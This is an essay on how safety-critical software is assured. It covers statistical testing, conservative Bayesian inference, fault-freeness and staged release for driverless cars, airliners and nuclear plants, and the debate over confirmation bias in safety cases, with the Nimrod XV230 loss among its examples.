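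Scenario tests aren't always the quickest way to find faults, either. Zhao and colleagues consider a fault that appears in only one type of scenario, with testing time divided equally among all types. With 100 types, each gets 1% of the tests. Scenario tests then find the fault far sooner than ordinary driving would if the faulty type makes up one in 10,000 real situations, but ordinary driving is quicker if it makes up a fifth of them.

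### Does software have a failure rate?

All of this assumes that software has a failure rate to estimate. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that the usual statistical models don't apply in most cases, because software doesn't wear out as metal does and a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time they recur. Tudor (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, had told Littlewood more bluntly that software has no "reliability" because only its environment is random.

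The standard answer is that the situations that trigger a fault occur at random. For example, braking software might always fail when a white lorry crosses in front of a low sun. The fault is not random, but if a car meets that situation on average once in 10 million miles, the software will fail at the same average rate. The rate will be different in another town, so it depends on both the software and its surroundings. Tudor accepts that the surroundings are random, so this part of the dispute is largely about wording and does not affect the risk to passengers.

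Daniels and Tudor have better arguments than that one. The simplest statistical model treats each run of a program as a trial with the same chance of failure, like tosses of one coin. They describe programs that don't fit this model. One has a counter and works 65,535 times, then fails on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. Another can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing, then fails on 29 February 2020.

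Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that both examples break the model's conditions. The model requires an engineer to define a trial and show that earlier trials don't affect later ones, usually by resetting the memory each time. In the leap-year case, the date is an input, and nobody has tested the date that matters. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call that kind of sampling error a textbook mistake and not a reason to give up statistics.

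The replies are right about the theory, but the leap-year example shows a practical difficulty. To sample the inputs properly, engineers have to know which ones matter, and Daniels and Tudor point out how hard it is to identify everything a program depends on. Arguing from design has the same difficulty, because engineers who don't realise that the date matters will also leave it off their list of hazards.

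The model fits some important systems. A reactor's emergency shutdown software may face less than one real demand a year, and engineers can reset it between tests. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, the main software-based protection system only had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, because other protection backed it up. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin (2016) likewise finds that the statistics work for reactor shutdown but not for airliner flight control.

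For airliners, Daniels and Tudor would rely on DO-178B and its successor, backed by formal proof where practicable. They point to nearly 30 years of service in which nobody attributed the loss of an airliner carrying passengers to software that failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini answer that this is a statistical argument without the numbers. To complete the argument, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most of those systems achieved a rate of one failure in a billion hours, and that following the guidelines was the reason. Even an excellent service record does not show that. A contributor to the same 2015 thread inferred that the critical computers on aircraft such as the A320 had demonstrated a rate of about one failure in 100 million hours, after hundreds of millions of hours in the air.

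### The dispute in December 2025

Engineers were still arguing about this in December 2025, when Ladkin posted the RAND study to the safety engineers' mailing list. Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, called its figure of 400 years for 8.8 billion miles of driving "just silly". Jones calculated that the same distance would take 14 years with 100,000 cars instead of RAND's 100, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year. On the same assumptions, the 275 million death-free miles would take about five months.

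Strigini replied that Jones had changed the question. RAND asked whether a developer could show by test driving that the cars were safe enough for mass operation, and 100,000 cars on public roads would already be mass operation. He added that regulators face the same difficulty with a new type of airliner, even though most past types have proved safe.

Koopman repeated his objection that software updates and changing roads can invalidate evidence from earlier miles, and added that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering human benchmark. They might count only crashes that were mostly their own car's fault, or compare their cars' record in easy driving conditions with a human average that includes dangerous ones. Les Chambers, another engineer on the list, went further, saying that changing a single line of code voids any claim based on safe operating hours. In his slides, Strigini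 treats that as too extreme because it seems crazy to give an improved car no credit for its predecessor's record, but he admits that it is hard to say how much credit to give.

Strigini agreed with Koopman that it is normally wrong to assume that neither the car nor the world changes, but he defended the calculation as a best case. If a developer's miles couldn't support the claim even if nothing changed, they can't support it on real roads. The calculation can expose an overconfident claim, although a claim that passes may still be false.

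Ladkin thought that a Bayesian version of the RAND calculation would give similar results. Strigini considered the Bayesian version more realistic, because nobody builds a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence in it before it drives. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) combine that prior confidence with the driving record using conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which assumes only the prior beliefs an assessor can defend. Strigini wrote that strong claims remain hard to prove this way, and that confidence after a safe record still depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.

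## The middle view: arguments supply prior confidence and testing does the rest

If an assessor's confidence after a safe record depends mainly on their confidence beforehand, it makes sense to build up that earlier confidence. Robin Bloomfield, co-founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International think a good safety case can do this. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they argue that regulators already certify airliners in roughly this way. Engineers check the requirements, design and code until they are, say, 95% sure that a system contains no critical fault. If it then runs for n hours without failing, it will probably run for another 10n, whereas test hours alone would give only an even chance of another n.

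Strigini, Littlewood and others at City, University of London developed the mathematics behind this claim, conservative Bayesian inference (CBI).

### The worst case that fits an assessor's beliefs

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, which describes how probable each possible failure rate was before testing. Few assessors could defend one, so many pick a convenient standard curve. But when the record contains no failures, the answer depends heavily on which curve they pick.

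CBI requires much less from the assessor. She states only her confidence T that the death rate per mile is no higher than some low target e. In 2020 Zhao and colleagues proved what she can conclude from that statement and n miles without a death.

Let p be the highest death rate she would accept. Clean miles always favour lower rates over higher ones. The most pessimistic belief that still fits her statement therefore puts probability T on a rate of exactly e, the worst rate in the good range. It puts the remaining 1 − T on a rate just above p, which is unacceptable but as hard as possible to detect. By Bayes' rule, her confidence that the true rate is p or lower is then at least

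T(1 − e)ⁿ / [T(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − T)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues set p at RAND's figure for human drivers, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, and e at a hundredth of that. The sum is easiest in odds. An assessor with T = 0.9 starts at 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the driving has to multiply her odds by 19/9. Since n clean miles multiply them by about exp(n(p − e)),

n = ln(19/9) / (p − e) ≈ 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

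The table gives the result for other starting points. The 10% and 90% rows are from Zhao and colleagues, and the 50% and 95% rows follow from the same formula.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Death-free miles for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |
| RAND's method, which uses no prior | 275 million |

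RAND's hundred cars could drive 69 million miles in a little over three years, instead of 12.5. The last CBI row shows that this saving depends on the assessor's prior confidence. If she is 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, she is already at least 90% sure that it is at least as safe as one. The 69 million miles raise that confidence from 90% to 95%, and the argument has to supply the initial 90%.

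Her statement also limits what she can conclude. She said that the rate was probably no higher than e, but gave no reason to believe it was lower. A rate of exactly e fits her statement, so no number of clean miles can give her confidence in anything lower. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) give an example in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. If the assessor's belief is about a rate of one failure in 1,000 demands, her conclusion will still be one in 1,000 after a billion demands without a failure. They call that prediction neither useful nor credible. To support a lower rate, she needs new evidence for it, such as further verification of the design.

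### After a death, an update or a move

A single death greatly increases the number of miles required. By the same theorem, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would then need about 1.6 billion miles in total instead of 69 million, while RAND's method raises its requirement only from 275 million to 435 million. The theorem's increase is larger because the assessor has claimed only that the rate is probably "no higher than e". The rate could be far lower, down to the one in 10¹⁵ that Zhao and colleagues allow for events like burst tyres, and a car that good would almost never kill anyone. On the most pessimistic reading of the assessor's claim, a death is therefore very strong evidence that the car's rate is above e.

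CBI can also account for changes to the car, which Koopman and others consider the main problem with counting miles. Suppose the old software drove 69 million miles without a death and the assessor is fairly sure that the new software is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles without a death she needs to have 95% confidence in the new version. The same calculation applies if the car moves to a new city.

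| Confidence that the new version or city is no worse | Further death-free miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If developers had a 1% doubt about an update, they would therefore have to test RAND's hundred cars for about ten months. They update their software much more often than that, so they would need to be almost certain that each update did no harm.

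The 170 million figure is higher than the 69 million needed for a completely new car because the assessor's 90% confidence was in the old software. Her only claim about the new software is that it is no worse than the old, and she is 80% confident of that. If she could defend the original 90% for the new version directly, the figure would fall to 69 million.

### Software with no faults

An assessor can escape the limit at e by setting it to zero. She then claims fault-freeness, meaning that the system contains no design fault that could cause the failure in question. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of n flights without a failure as

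F + (1 − F)(1 − q)ⁿ

where F is the probability that the software has no such fault and q is its chance of failing on each flight if it does have one. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays where it is. The chance of getting through all future operation is therefore at least F, however long the system runs.

An ordinary failure rate gives no such floor. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, give the example of a reactor shutdown system. Its failure probability has to be about one in 10,000 for 99% confidence that it will work on all of 100 demands, and about one in a million for the same confidence over 10,000 demands. But an assessor who is 99% sure that the system has no faults is 99% sure that it will work on any number of demands.

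Zhao and colleagues suggest that, for simple systems, the claim that software has no faults is more believable than the claim that it rarely fails, though it may seem bolder. Someone who claims one failure in a billion hours seems to concede that the software has faults, and then has to explain how anyone could know that they cause failures so rarely. To support a claim of no faults, one can point to a design simple enough for its makers to have got it right.

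This also helps explain why the aviation guidelines add hardly any objectives for software that must fail a hundred times less often. Rushby and colleagues say the extra work makes engineers more confident of the same claim, that the software has no serious fault.

The arguments could still be wrong. If F is 99%, there is a 1% chance that the software is faulty, and faulty software might fail on every flight. Bishop and colleagues give two examples from expensive, carefully checked projects. The early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the control system on the first Ariane 5 was certain to destroy the rocket. Arguments can evidently miss faults this serious, but realistic tests tend to find them early.

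### Releasing in stages

Bishop and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence to decide how quickly a fleet should grow. Suppose that a system has operated for some time without a mishap, and the assessor wants to know its chance of getting through k times as much operation again. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived this far. The answer is

[F + (1 − F)xᵏ⁺¹] / [F + (1 − F)x]

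The assessor doesn't know x, so she uses the value between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest chance of no mishap. If x is close to 0, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed by now, and if x is close to 1, it fails so rarely that it will probably survive the next period too. The chance is therefore lowest somewhere in between. With F = 0.9 and k = 5, the minimum is 94.0%, at x ≈ 0.69.

That agrees with the 0.94 in the paper. Strigini's 2021 slides give "better than 94.5%" for the same case, which is slightly too high. The formula gives about 94.5% when the future period is four times as long as the past one. To get 95% when it is five times as long, the prior confidence has to be 92%.

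The table below, from Bishop and colleagues, shows the prior confidence an assessor needs for each of three levels of confidence in the next period.

| Length of next period, compared with the clean record | For 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 times | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| The same | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |

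The clean record adds almost nothing in the top row, as Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993, but a great deal in the bottom row. There, an assessor who gives the system at most a 50% chance of being fault-free can still be 95% confident that it will get through a short next step without failing.

The steps get longer if all goes well. In Strigini's example, one vehicle runs for a year without a mishap, which supports five more vehicle-years of operation. If those are also free of mishaps, the six vehicle-years on record support another 30. The company can use these up quickly with a large fleet or slowly with a small one.

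A failure-free record covers less calendar time when the fleet is growing. If a factory produces vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so accumulating six times as much operation takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long. One year without failures then covers roughly the next year and a half. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company doubles production after five years, and the period it can be confident about drops from 7.2 years to 5.8.

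At 90% prior confidence, each of these stages could carry a 6% risk of a mishap. Judged from the first day, the total risk over all the stages is still at most 10%, because the chance of never having a mishap is at least F, which is 90% here. This assumes the 90% was right.

Strigini accepts that nobody can guarantee a failure rate of one in 100 million or better for a model's whole lifetime. With staged release, the developer shows only that the next stage is acceptably safe, and has to stop if something goes wrong. The method can't support any confidence in the system after a mishap, since one mishap proves that the system wasn't fault-free. Bishop and colleagues think this limit is reasonable early on, but a large fleet of cars will eventually kill someone even if it is much safer than human drivers. They recommend the method for the first period on public roads, and for the whole life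 of small fleets in places like mines and factories.

### What the aircraft record supports

The best evidence for the middle view is the safety record of airliner software. By 2013 the Airbus A320 and its sister models had made some 80 million flights, averaging just under two hours each. Rushby, in *Explaining Software Certification*, puts their record at about 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure. On that record alone, there is an even chance of another 100 million hours without one, and only about a 9% chance of another billion. Rushby finds it almost easier to believe that the software has no serious faults than that it has faults that show up less than once in 100 million hours.

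Staging also explains how regulators could approve a new airliner before any such record existed. Rushby and colleagues estimate that a new type makes about 1,000 test flights. If ten aircraft enter service in the first six months, they will make something like 10,000 flights, or ten times as many. By the table above, 93% prior confidence is enough for 95% confidence in that first period, and each clean period then supports a longer one. (Rushby has heard certifiers say that they wait a while before flying on a new type.)

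Rushby suggests 99% as a reasonable prior confidence for software that meets the strictest guidelines. Under the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule for a method with a perfect record, reaching that figure would take 98 successes out of 98. There have been far fewer families of airliner with computerised flight controls. Twenty successes out of 20 would give about 95%. In 2014, Rushby and colleagues proposed finding better figures by either counting systems that had never failed or asking certifiers how many out of 100 approved systems they would expect to fail. In 2022, Bishop and colleagues were still calling for case studies on how to choose such numbers.

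The record also looks cleaner if one counts only software that violated its requirements. Rushby's definition of fault-freeness is stricter, because it covers what the requirements should have been. He describes a 2005 flight from Hong Kong to London in which two of an Airbus A340's engines stopped for lack of fuel. Both fuel computers had faults. The system gave control to the one it rated healthier, but that one couldn't send commands, and the system kept the backups switched off because neither computer had failed completely. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Rushby calls this software correct but imperfect, and says that flawed requirements are the main source of failures in aircraft software. By the same standard, the A320 overrun at Warsaw, which killed two people, should count against the A320's record.

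The Boeing 737 MAX is a much worse case. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of these airliners crashed and killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do, so the crashes don't contradict Daniels and Tudor, who counted only software that failed to implement its requirements. But the crashes are evidence against any claim that the aircraft's software was fault-free in Rushby's sense. Boeing hadn't classed a false activation of MCAS as catastrophic, so it hadn't held MCAS to the strictest standard. A defender could cite this in reply, but deciding how dangerous a failure would be is part of the safety argument, and Boeing got that decision wrong.

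One such case matters when there are so few aircraft families to count. If one of 20 comparable families turned out to have a deadly fault, the same rule of succession would reduce an assessor's confidence in the next family from 95% to 91%, doubling her doubt.

The MAX is also a test of staged release. It entered service in May 2017. If deliveries were steady, an assessor with 92% prior confidence would have concluded after a clean first year that there was a 95% chance of no such accident in the next 17 months. The first crash came five months into that period. This doesn't refute the method, which allowed a 5% chance of an accident. Its response to the crash is more to its credit, because one crash caused by the design leaves no confidence in further operation, and the aircraft would have stopped flying. Regulators let it continue, and the second crash followed less than five months later.

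### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant that started up in 1995, had a computer-based primary protection system designed to deal with every fault. A secondary system without computers covered the more likely faults, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1989). According to a later answer, in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the nuclear inspectors would not consent to the use of the software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

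Much of that case concerned the quality of the software. Welbourne's *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* lists reviews of the documents and code, an independent assessment, and a check that the code installed in the machines matched the source code. The operator also had to trace each requirement through to the program. Ward's *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (1993) describes how analysts also examined the finished code without running it. Statistical testing was done in addition to these checks.

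About 3,000 tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the system meets the required rate of one failure in 1,000 demands, and 99% confidence would take about 4,600. That is a modest target for so much effort. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), from a study group that Littlewood chaired and Bloomfield sat on, similarly concludes that the reliability anyone can demonstrate for software in general is "quite modest", and that safety cases shouldn't depend on more. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for British inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (ONR, 2023), still gives one failure in 10,000 demands as the best that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system, but leaves room for a lower figure if software engineering improves.

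Reactors often need more than that. Welbourne explains that some faults can occur up to ten times a year, while regulators typically want less than one release of radioactivity in a million years. The protection systems together must therefore fail no more than about once in 10 million demands. Plants achieve this by combining two systems, provided that the two fail independently. The 1998 study group did not believe claims of complete independence between two software systems. Sizewell B's secondary system has no software, so that objection doesn't apply.

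Sizewell B is a good example of using an argument and a test together, but it doesn't show that the argument reduced the amount of testing. According to Rushby, nuclear regulators have traditionally taken no credit for good engineering when they set the failure rate. They treat the software as if it certainly had faults and use tests to determine how often it fails. ONR asks for both "production excellence" and independent checks, including statistical tests, and neither makes up for the absence of the other.

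Rushby would like regulators to give some credit for good engineering. If it makes the software 90% likely to be fault-free, then tests that show a failure probability of one in 1,000 for faulty software support an overall figure of one in 10,000. That would cut the testing by a factor of ten. British plans have not reduced testing in this way. University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* reports that in 2017 the developers of Hinkley Point C proposed 50,000 tests of its protection system for 99% confidence. That is enough to show a failure probability of one in 10,000 demands without relying on any argument.

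The Darlington plant in Canada came closer to the middle view. Welbourne reports that it had two computer-based shutdown systems, each with a claimed failure probability of about one in 10,000, and that engineers ran about 10,000 successful tests to build confidence. Alone, 10,000 clean tests of a system show only that its failure probability is below about one in 3,300, at 95% confidence. Under the CBI formula, an assessor could accept the claimed figure if she was already about 87% sure before testing that the system was fault-free. The Canadian regulators also demanded a great deal of extra analysis, including a formal statement of the requirements, before they were satisfied.

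### Where 90% could come from for a machine-learned car

Reactor shutdown software is fairly simple, and engineers can say exactly what it should do, but they can't do that for the neural networks that driverless cars depend on. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires a nearly complete understanding of how a system works and what its hazards are. They apply their method mainly to conventional software and deal with machine learning elsewhere.

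Zhao and colleagues (2020) explain what T = 0.9 is supposed to mean. An assessor should ask what fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out after extensive operation to be as safe as their makers hoped, and then lower that figure a little to allow for misleading data.

For driverless cars, that brings back the statistical burden and makes it much larger. The target in the 69 million mile example is one death in about 9 billion miles. By the rule of three, showing that one earlier model had met it would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. To be 90% confident about the next model, an assessor would need to show that eight earlier models had all met the target, which would take 220 billion miles. Americans drive that far in about a month, so a mature industry could perhaps collect the data one day, but it wouldn't be available for the first few models.

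The alternative is to get the confidence from a part of the car that doesn't learn. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety monitor, similar to the small checking program Jackson and colleagues proposed. Bishop and colleagues think such a monitor could plausibly be fault-free in a mine or a factory, where the surroundings are simple and nobody minds if the vehicle stops often. They don't claim this for cars on public roads, where traffic can be dangerous in ways a simple monitor won't detect and passengers want trips to take about as long as they would with a human driver. Strigini said in 2021 that the strong prior claims needed for road cars were "not commonly believable as of now".

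An assessor who starts with too little confidence may not be able to make up for it by testing longer. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who doubts that each run is independent of the last. An unsafe system whose failures come in clusters can run for a very long time without failing, so a long record without failures could mean either that the system is safe or that its next cluster hasn't arrived. Salako and Zhao show that if her prior confidence is too low, more failure-free tests eventually make her less confident that the system is safe enough.

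For road cars, this method justifies only a small first step. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, simulation and track tests give the decision-maker 80% confidence that a car will have no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres. She wants a 90% chance of no accident during road tests. The staged release table then allows her three times as much further operation as has already been completed. One car runs for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. After these 13 vehicle-months without an accident, she can allow 39 more, so the nine cars can continue for a little over four months. This works only for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months, or a million kilometres, because beyond that the accident rate she has assumed is no longer small enough to treat as zero.

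## The case against safety cases: confirmation bias

An assessor gets her 80% or 90% prior confidence largely from reading an argument, and the people who write that argument usually want the system approved. Nancy Leveson thinks this is a basic defect of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she reserves the term for an argument for why a system is safe, and she objects to asking anyone to write one. Because of confirmation bias, people who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, give less weight to evidence that it isn't, and stop looking when they have enough.

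Hazard analysis starts from the opposite question of how the system could hurt someone. Finding a problem is a success for an engineer doing hazard analysis but a setback for someone writing a safety case. Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020) reports a talk in which Leveson said that hazard analysis can find problems but can never prove that there are none. Engineers therefore misuse it when they try to prove safety, and their goal should be "exploration" rather than "confirmation".

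Leveson wants engineers to work out safety requirements while they design the system, instead of evaluating its safety afterwards. For regulation, she prefers standards like MIL-STD-882, an American military standard that requires developers to carry out specific tasks, including hazard analysis. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on the safety engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) argued that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the developer doesn't choose what to tell the regulator.

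She also wrote that some American companies were promoting safety cases as a way to escape strict procedural standards, and that regulators would struggle to find people able to judge the arguments. In a later message in the same thread, she described a new air traffic control standard that set goals instead of tasks. A long list of experts from both sides of the Atlantic had vetted it, but her team easily found important cases missing from the supporting analysis, and she thought the probabilities came "from thin air". She conceded that requiring tasks is imperfect, but thought it worse to set goals before engineers have methods to tell whether a design meets them.

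Once the tasks in her approach are complete, somebody still has to decide whether the system is safe enough to release, and a list of problems found and fixed doesn't settle that.

### Nimrod XV230

The disaster that critics of safety cases cite most is the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft. On 2 September 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described his official inquiry's finding that fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

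The Nimrod had a safety case whose conclusion was that the aircraft was safe. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had finished it 18 months before the crash, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books).

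The engineers had identified the hazard. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's summary, which lists a fire at the hot duct as hazard H73. BAE Systems left it "open", meaning unresolved, and "unclassified". It had left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified. According to Army Technology, the leader of the ministry's team later said that the analysis had graded an explosion in that bay as "improbable". He thought a higher grade would have been right and would have led to further action.

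In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the Nimrod safety case "riddled with errors" and concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. The ministry accepted it during a PowerPoint session. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the review as saying that the ministry and QinetiQ had failed to ask "intelligent questions".

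The review traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The bias therefore came partly from operating experience, which is supposed to be a check on the argument. That experience was also weak evidence of safety, because fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had raised no alarm, the aircraft were ageing, and the air force had been flying them harder since the late 1990s. The middle view treats the argument and the operating record as separate sources of confidence. On the Nimrod, belief in the record shaped the argument, so an assessor who combined the two would have counted the same 30 years twice.

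The Nimrod accident only partly supports Leveson. Haddon-Cave shared one of her criticisms, finding that military safety cases in general argued that a platform was safe instead of examining why it might not be, and so tended to become "self-fulfilling prophesies". But BAE Systems and the ministry did carry out a hazard analysis, which Leveson's preferred standard requires, and it listed the fatal hazard. They failed to take it seriously. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, treats what happened as malpractice, essentially a failure to disclose known hazards, which ordinary management discipline should prevent.

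Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable". He recommended that the armed services rename them "risk cases" and write short ones themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment.

### Whether prescriptive rules avoid the bias

Several engineers on the mailing list doubted that prescribing tasks would cure confirmation bias. Les Chambers, who had written the safety case for a control system on an underground railway in Asia, pointed out that a developer can be selective about the evidence it gives a regulator under any regime. A design review can produce impressive paperwork and find nothing. His own project didn't fit Leveson's division, because the railway standard prescribed the engineering process and also required a safety case. Ladkin asked why the people who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from confirmation bias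 if it is such a big problem. Another message, in the thread *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, said that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and that assessors approach both the same way.

These are experienced engineers' impressions, and people find it hard to notice their own biases. The Boeing 737 MAX is better evidence that prescribed tasks aren't enough. Aviation's certification process prescribes many tasks, and Boeing still judged a false activation of MCAS to be less than catastrophic. Requiring a task prevents a developer from skipping it, but the person who does the work can still be too optimistic about the result.

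Peter Wilkinson, a consultant who had helped develop Britain's offshore safety case regime as a regulator, reviewed Leveson's paper in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He agrees that it is difficult to provide evidence that something is safe, but says that prescriptive rules have the same problem, since they amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe. He accepts the danger of confirmation bias and says it is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge.

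Three researchers at the University of York, where much of the modern safety case method originated, also concede part of Leveson's criticism. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias credible. They say some other criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Early researchers on the method, at York and at Adelard, told engineers to develop the case alongside the design. This defends the method, but the Nimrod's safety case still came decades after the aircraft was designed.

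### Accident rates with and without safety cases

The most direct evidence would be a comparison of accident rates. Leveson wrote in 2011 that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, "have experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that published figures for the North Sea don't support her claim. But the British figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they can't show whether the regime raised or lowered accident rates.

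By 2014 Leveson was herself warning against such comparisons. When a director of Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory mentioned the country's good record on workplace safety, she replied that it predated safety cases by at least a century. She wrote that linking national accident rates to styles of regulation was "dicey at best" because industries, technology and politics differ so much. Her warning seems right, and it applies equally to her claim about offshore oil. It also weakens her favourite example, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme for submarines, which has an outstanding record and uses no safety cases. Wilkinson notes that one organisation runs that fleet, which has only a few classes of boat, while oil platforms are mostly unique and belong to many companies.

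Disasters are also too rare to show quickly whether safety cases prevent them. If an industry has one disaster every ten years on average, it would need about 30 years without one under a new regime to show, at 95% confidence, that disasters had become rarer. Even then, the regime might not be the reason. No sound comparison of major accident rates with and without safety cases appears to exist.

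The other evidence about the overall value of safety cases is mostly opinion. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the claim that Britain's safety case rules improved the way companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so rigorously before writing a safety case. This counts against the idea that safety cases stop people looking for hazards, but the review dealt with perceived benefits. Habli and colleagues say that the main study of whether safety cases work, published in 2017, relies entirely on literature and interviews. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that little is known even about what safety experts think of them. Engineers affected by confirmation bias would presumably also report that their safety cases had gone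 well.

### How many flaws reviewers find

Researchers have measured, on a small scale, how reviewers read safety cases. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) examined three real safety cases. Two team members separately marked all the faulty reasoning they could find, then compared their results.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
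|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

(Reviewer A also marked a third passage in the Swiss case, but the two later agreed that its reasoning was sound.)

The most common flaw in the first case was evidence that didn't support the claim above it. For example, the case offered four statements as good evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of them said only that somebody had specified various parts of the training. A reader who expects the training to be good could easily accept these statements as evidence.

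The two reviewers found mostly different fallacies in the first case. All four of the fallacies that both found were of this kind. Their marking methods exaggerate the difference, because Reviewer B marked every instance of one repeated bad inference while A marked only the first few. But among the other kinds of fallacy, A found ten and B found three, with none in common.

The third case allows a rough estimate of how many fallacies both reviewers missed. B found four of the ten fallacies that A found, or 40%. If B found 40% of all the fallacies, B's total of eight implies that there were about 20. The reviewers found 14 between them, so both missed about six. This assumes that they worked independently and that all the fallacies were equally easy to spot. Some are more obvious than others, so the number missed was probably higher.

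The study had only two reviewers and three documents, two of them preliminary, so it can't show how common such flaws are. The reviewers judged the reasoning, not the safety of the systems, and a system with a badly argued safety case may still be safe. The study also doesn't measure confirmation bias, because the reviewers were looking for mistakes and had no stake in the result. They still missed a lot, and a reviewer who hopes to approve the system will probably miss more.

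A better experiment would plant known fallacies in a safety case, tell only some reviewers that the system is probably safe, and count how many fallacies each group finds. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) writes that researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. Psychologists have good evidence for the bias in general, but we can only guess how large it is in safety cases.

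### Remedies

One remedy is to have the writers argue that the system is unsafe. Matthew Squair, an Australian engineer on the mailing list, said he would have more faith in a case that argued why its writers thought the system was unsafe (Squair (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*). Haddon-Cave changed the name from "safety case" to "risk case" for a similar purpose. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) likewise answers Leveson by requiring a good case to address why the system might not be safe. A developer can go further and have a separate team write a full argument that the top-level claim is false.

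Another way to counter confirmation bias is to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. Rushby suggests imagining a situation in which the claim is false but the evidence would look the same. For example, the campus shuttle stopped for a dummy in all 600 trials, but perhaps it detected the dummy only because nothing else was standing on the track. The university could repeat the trials among parked cars and lamp posts, or keep the shuttle off crowded streets. If it does neither and knowingly accepts the risk, the defeater becomes a residual doubt. In each case, engineers write down the defeater and what they did about it, so that a reviewer can see which objections they considered.

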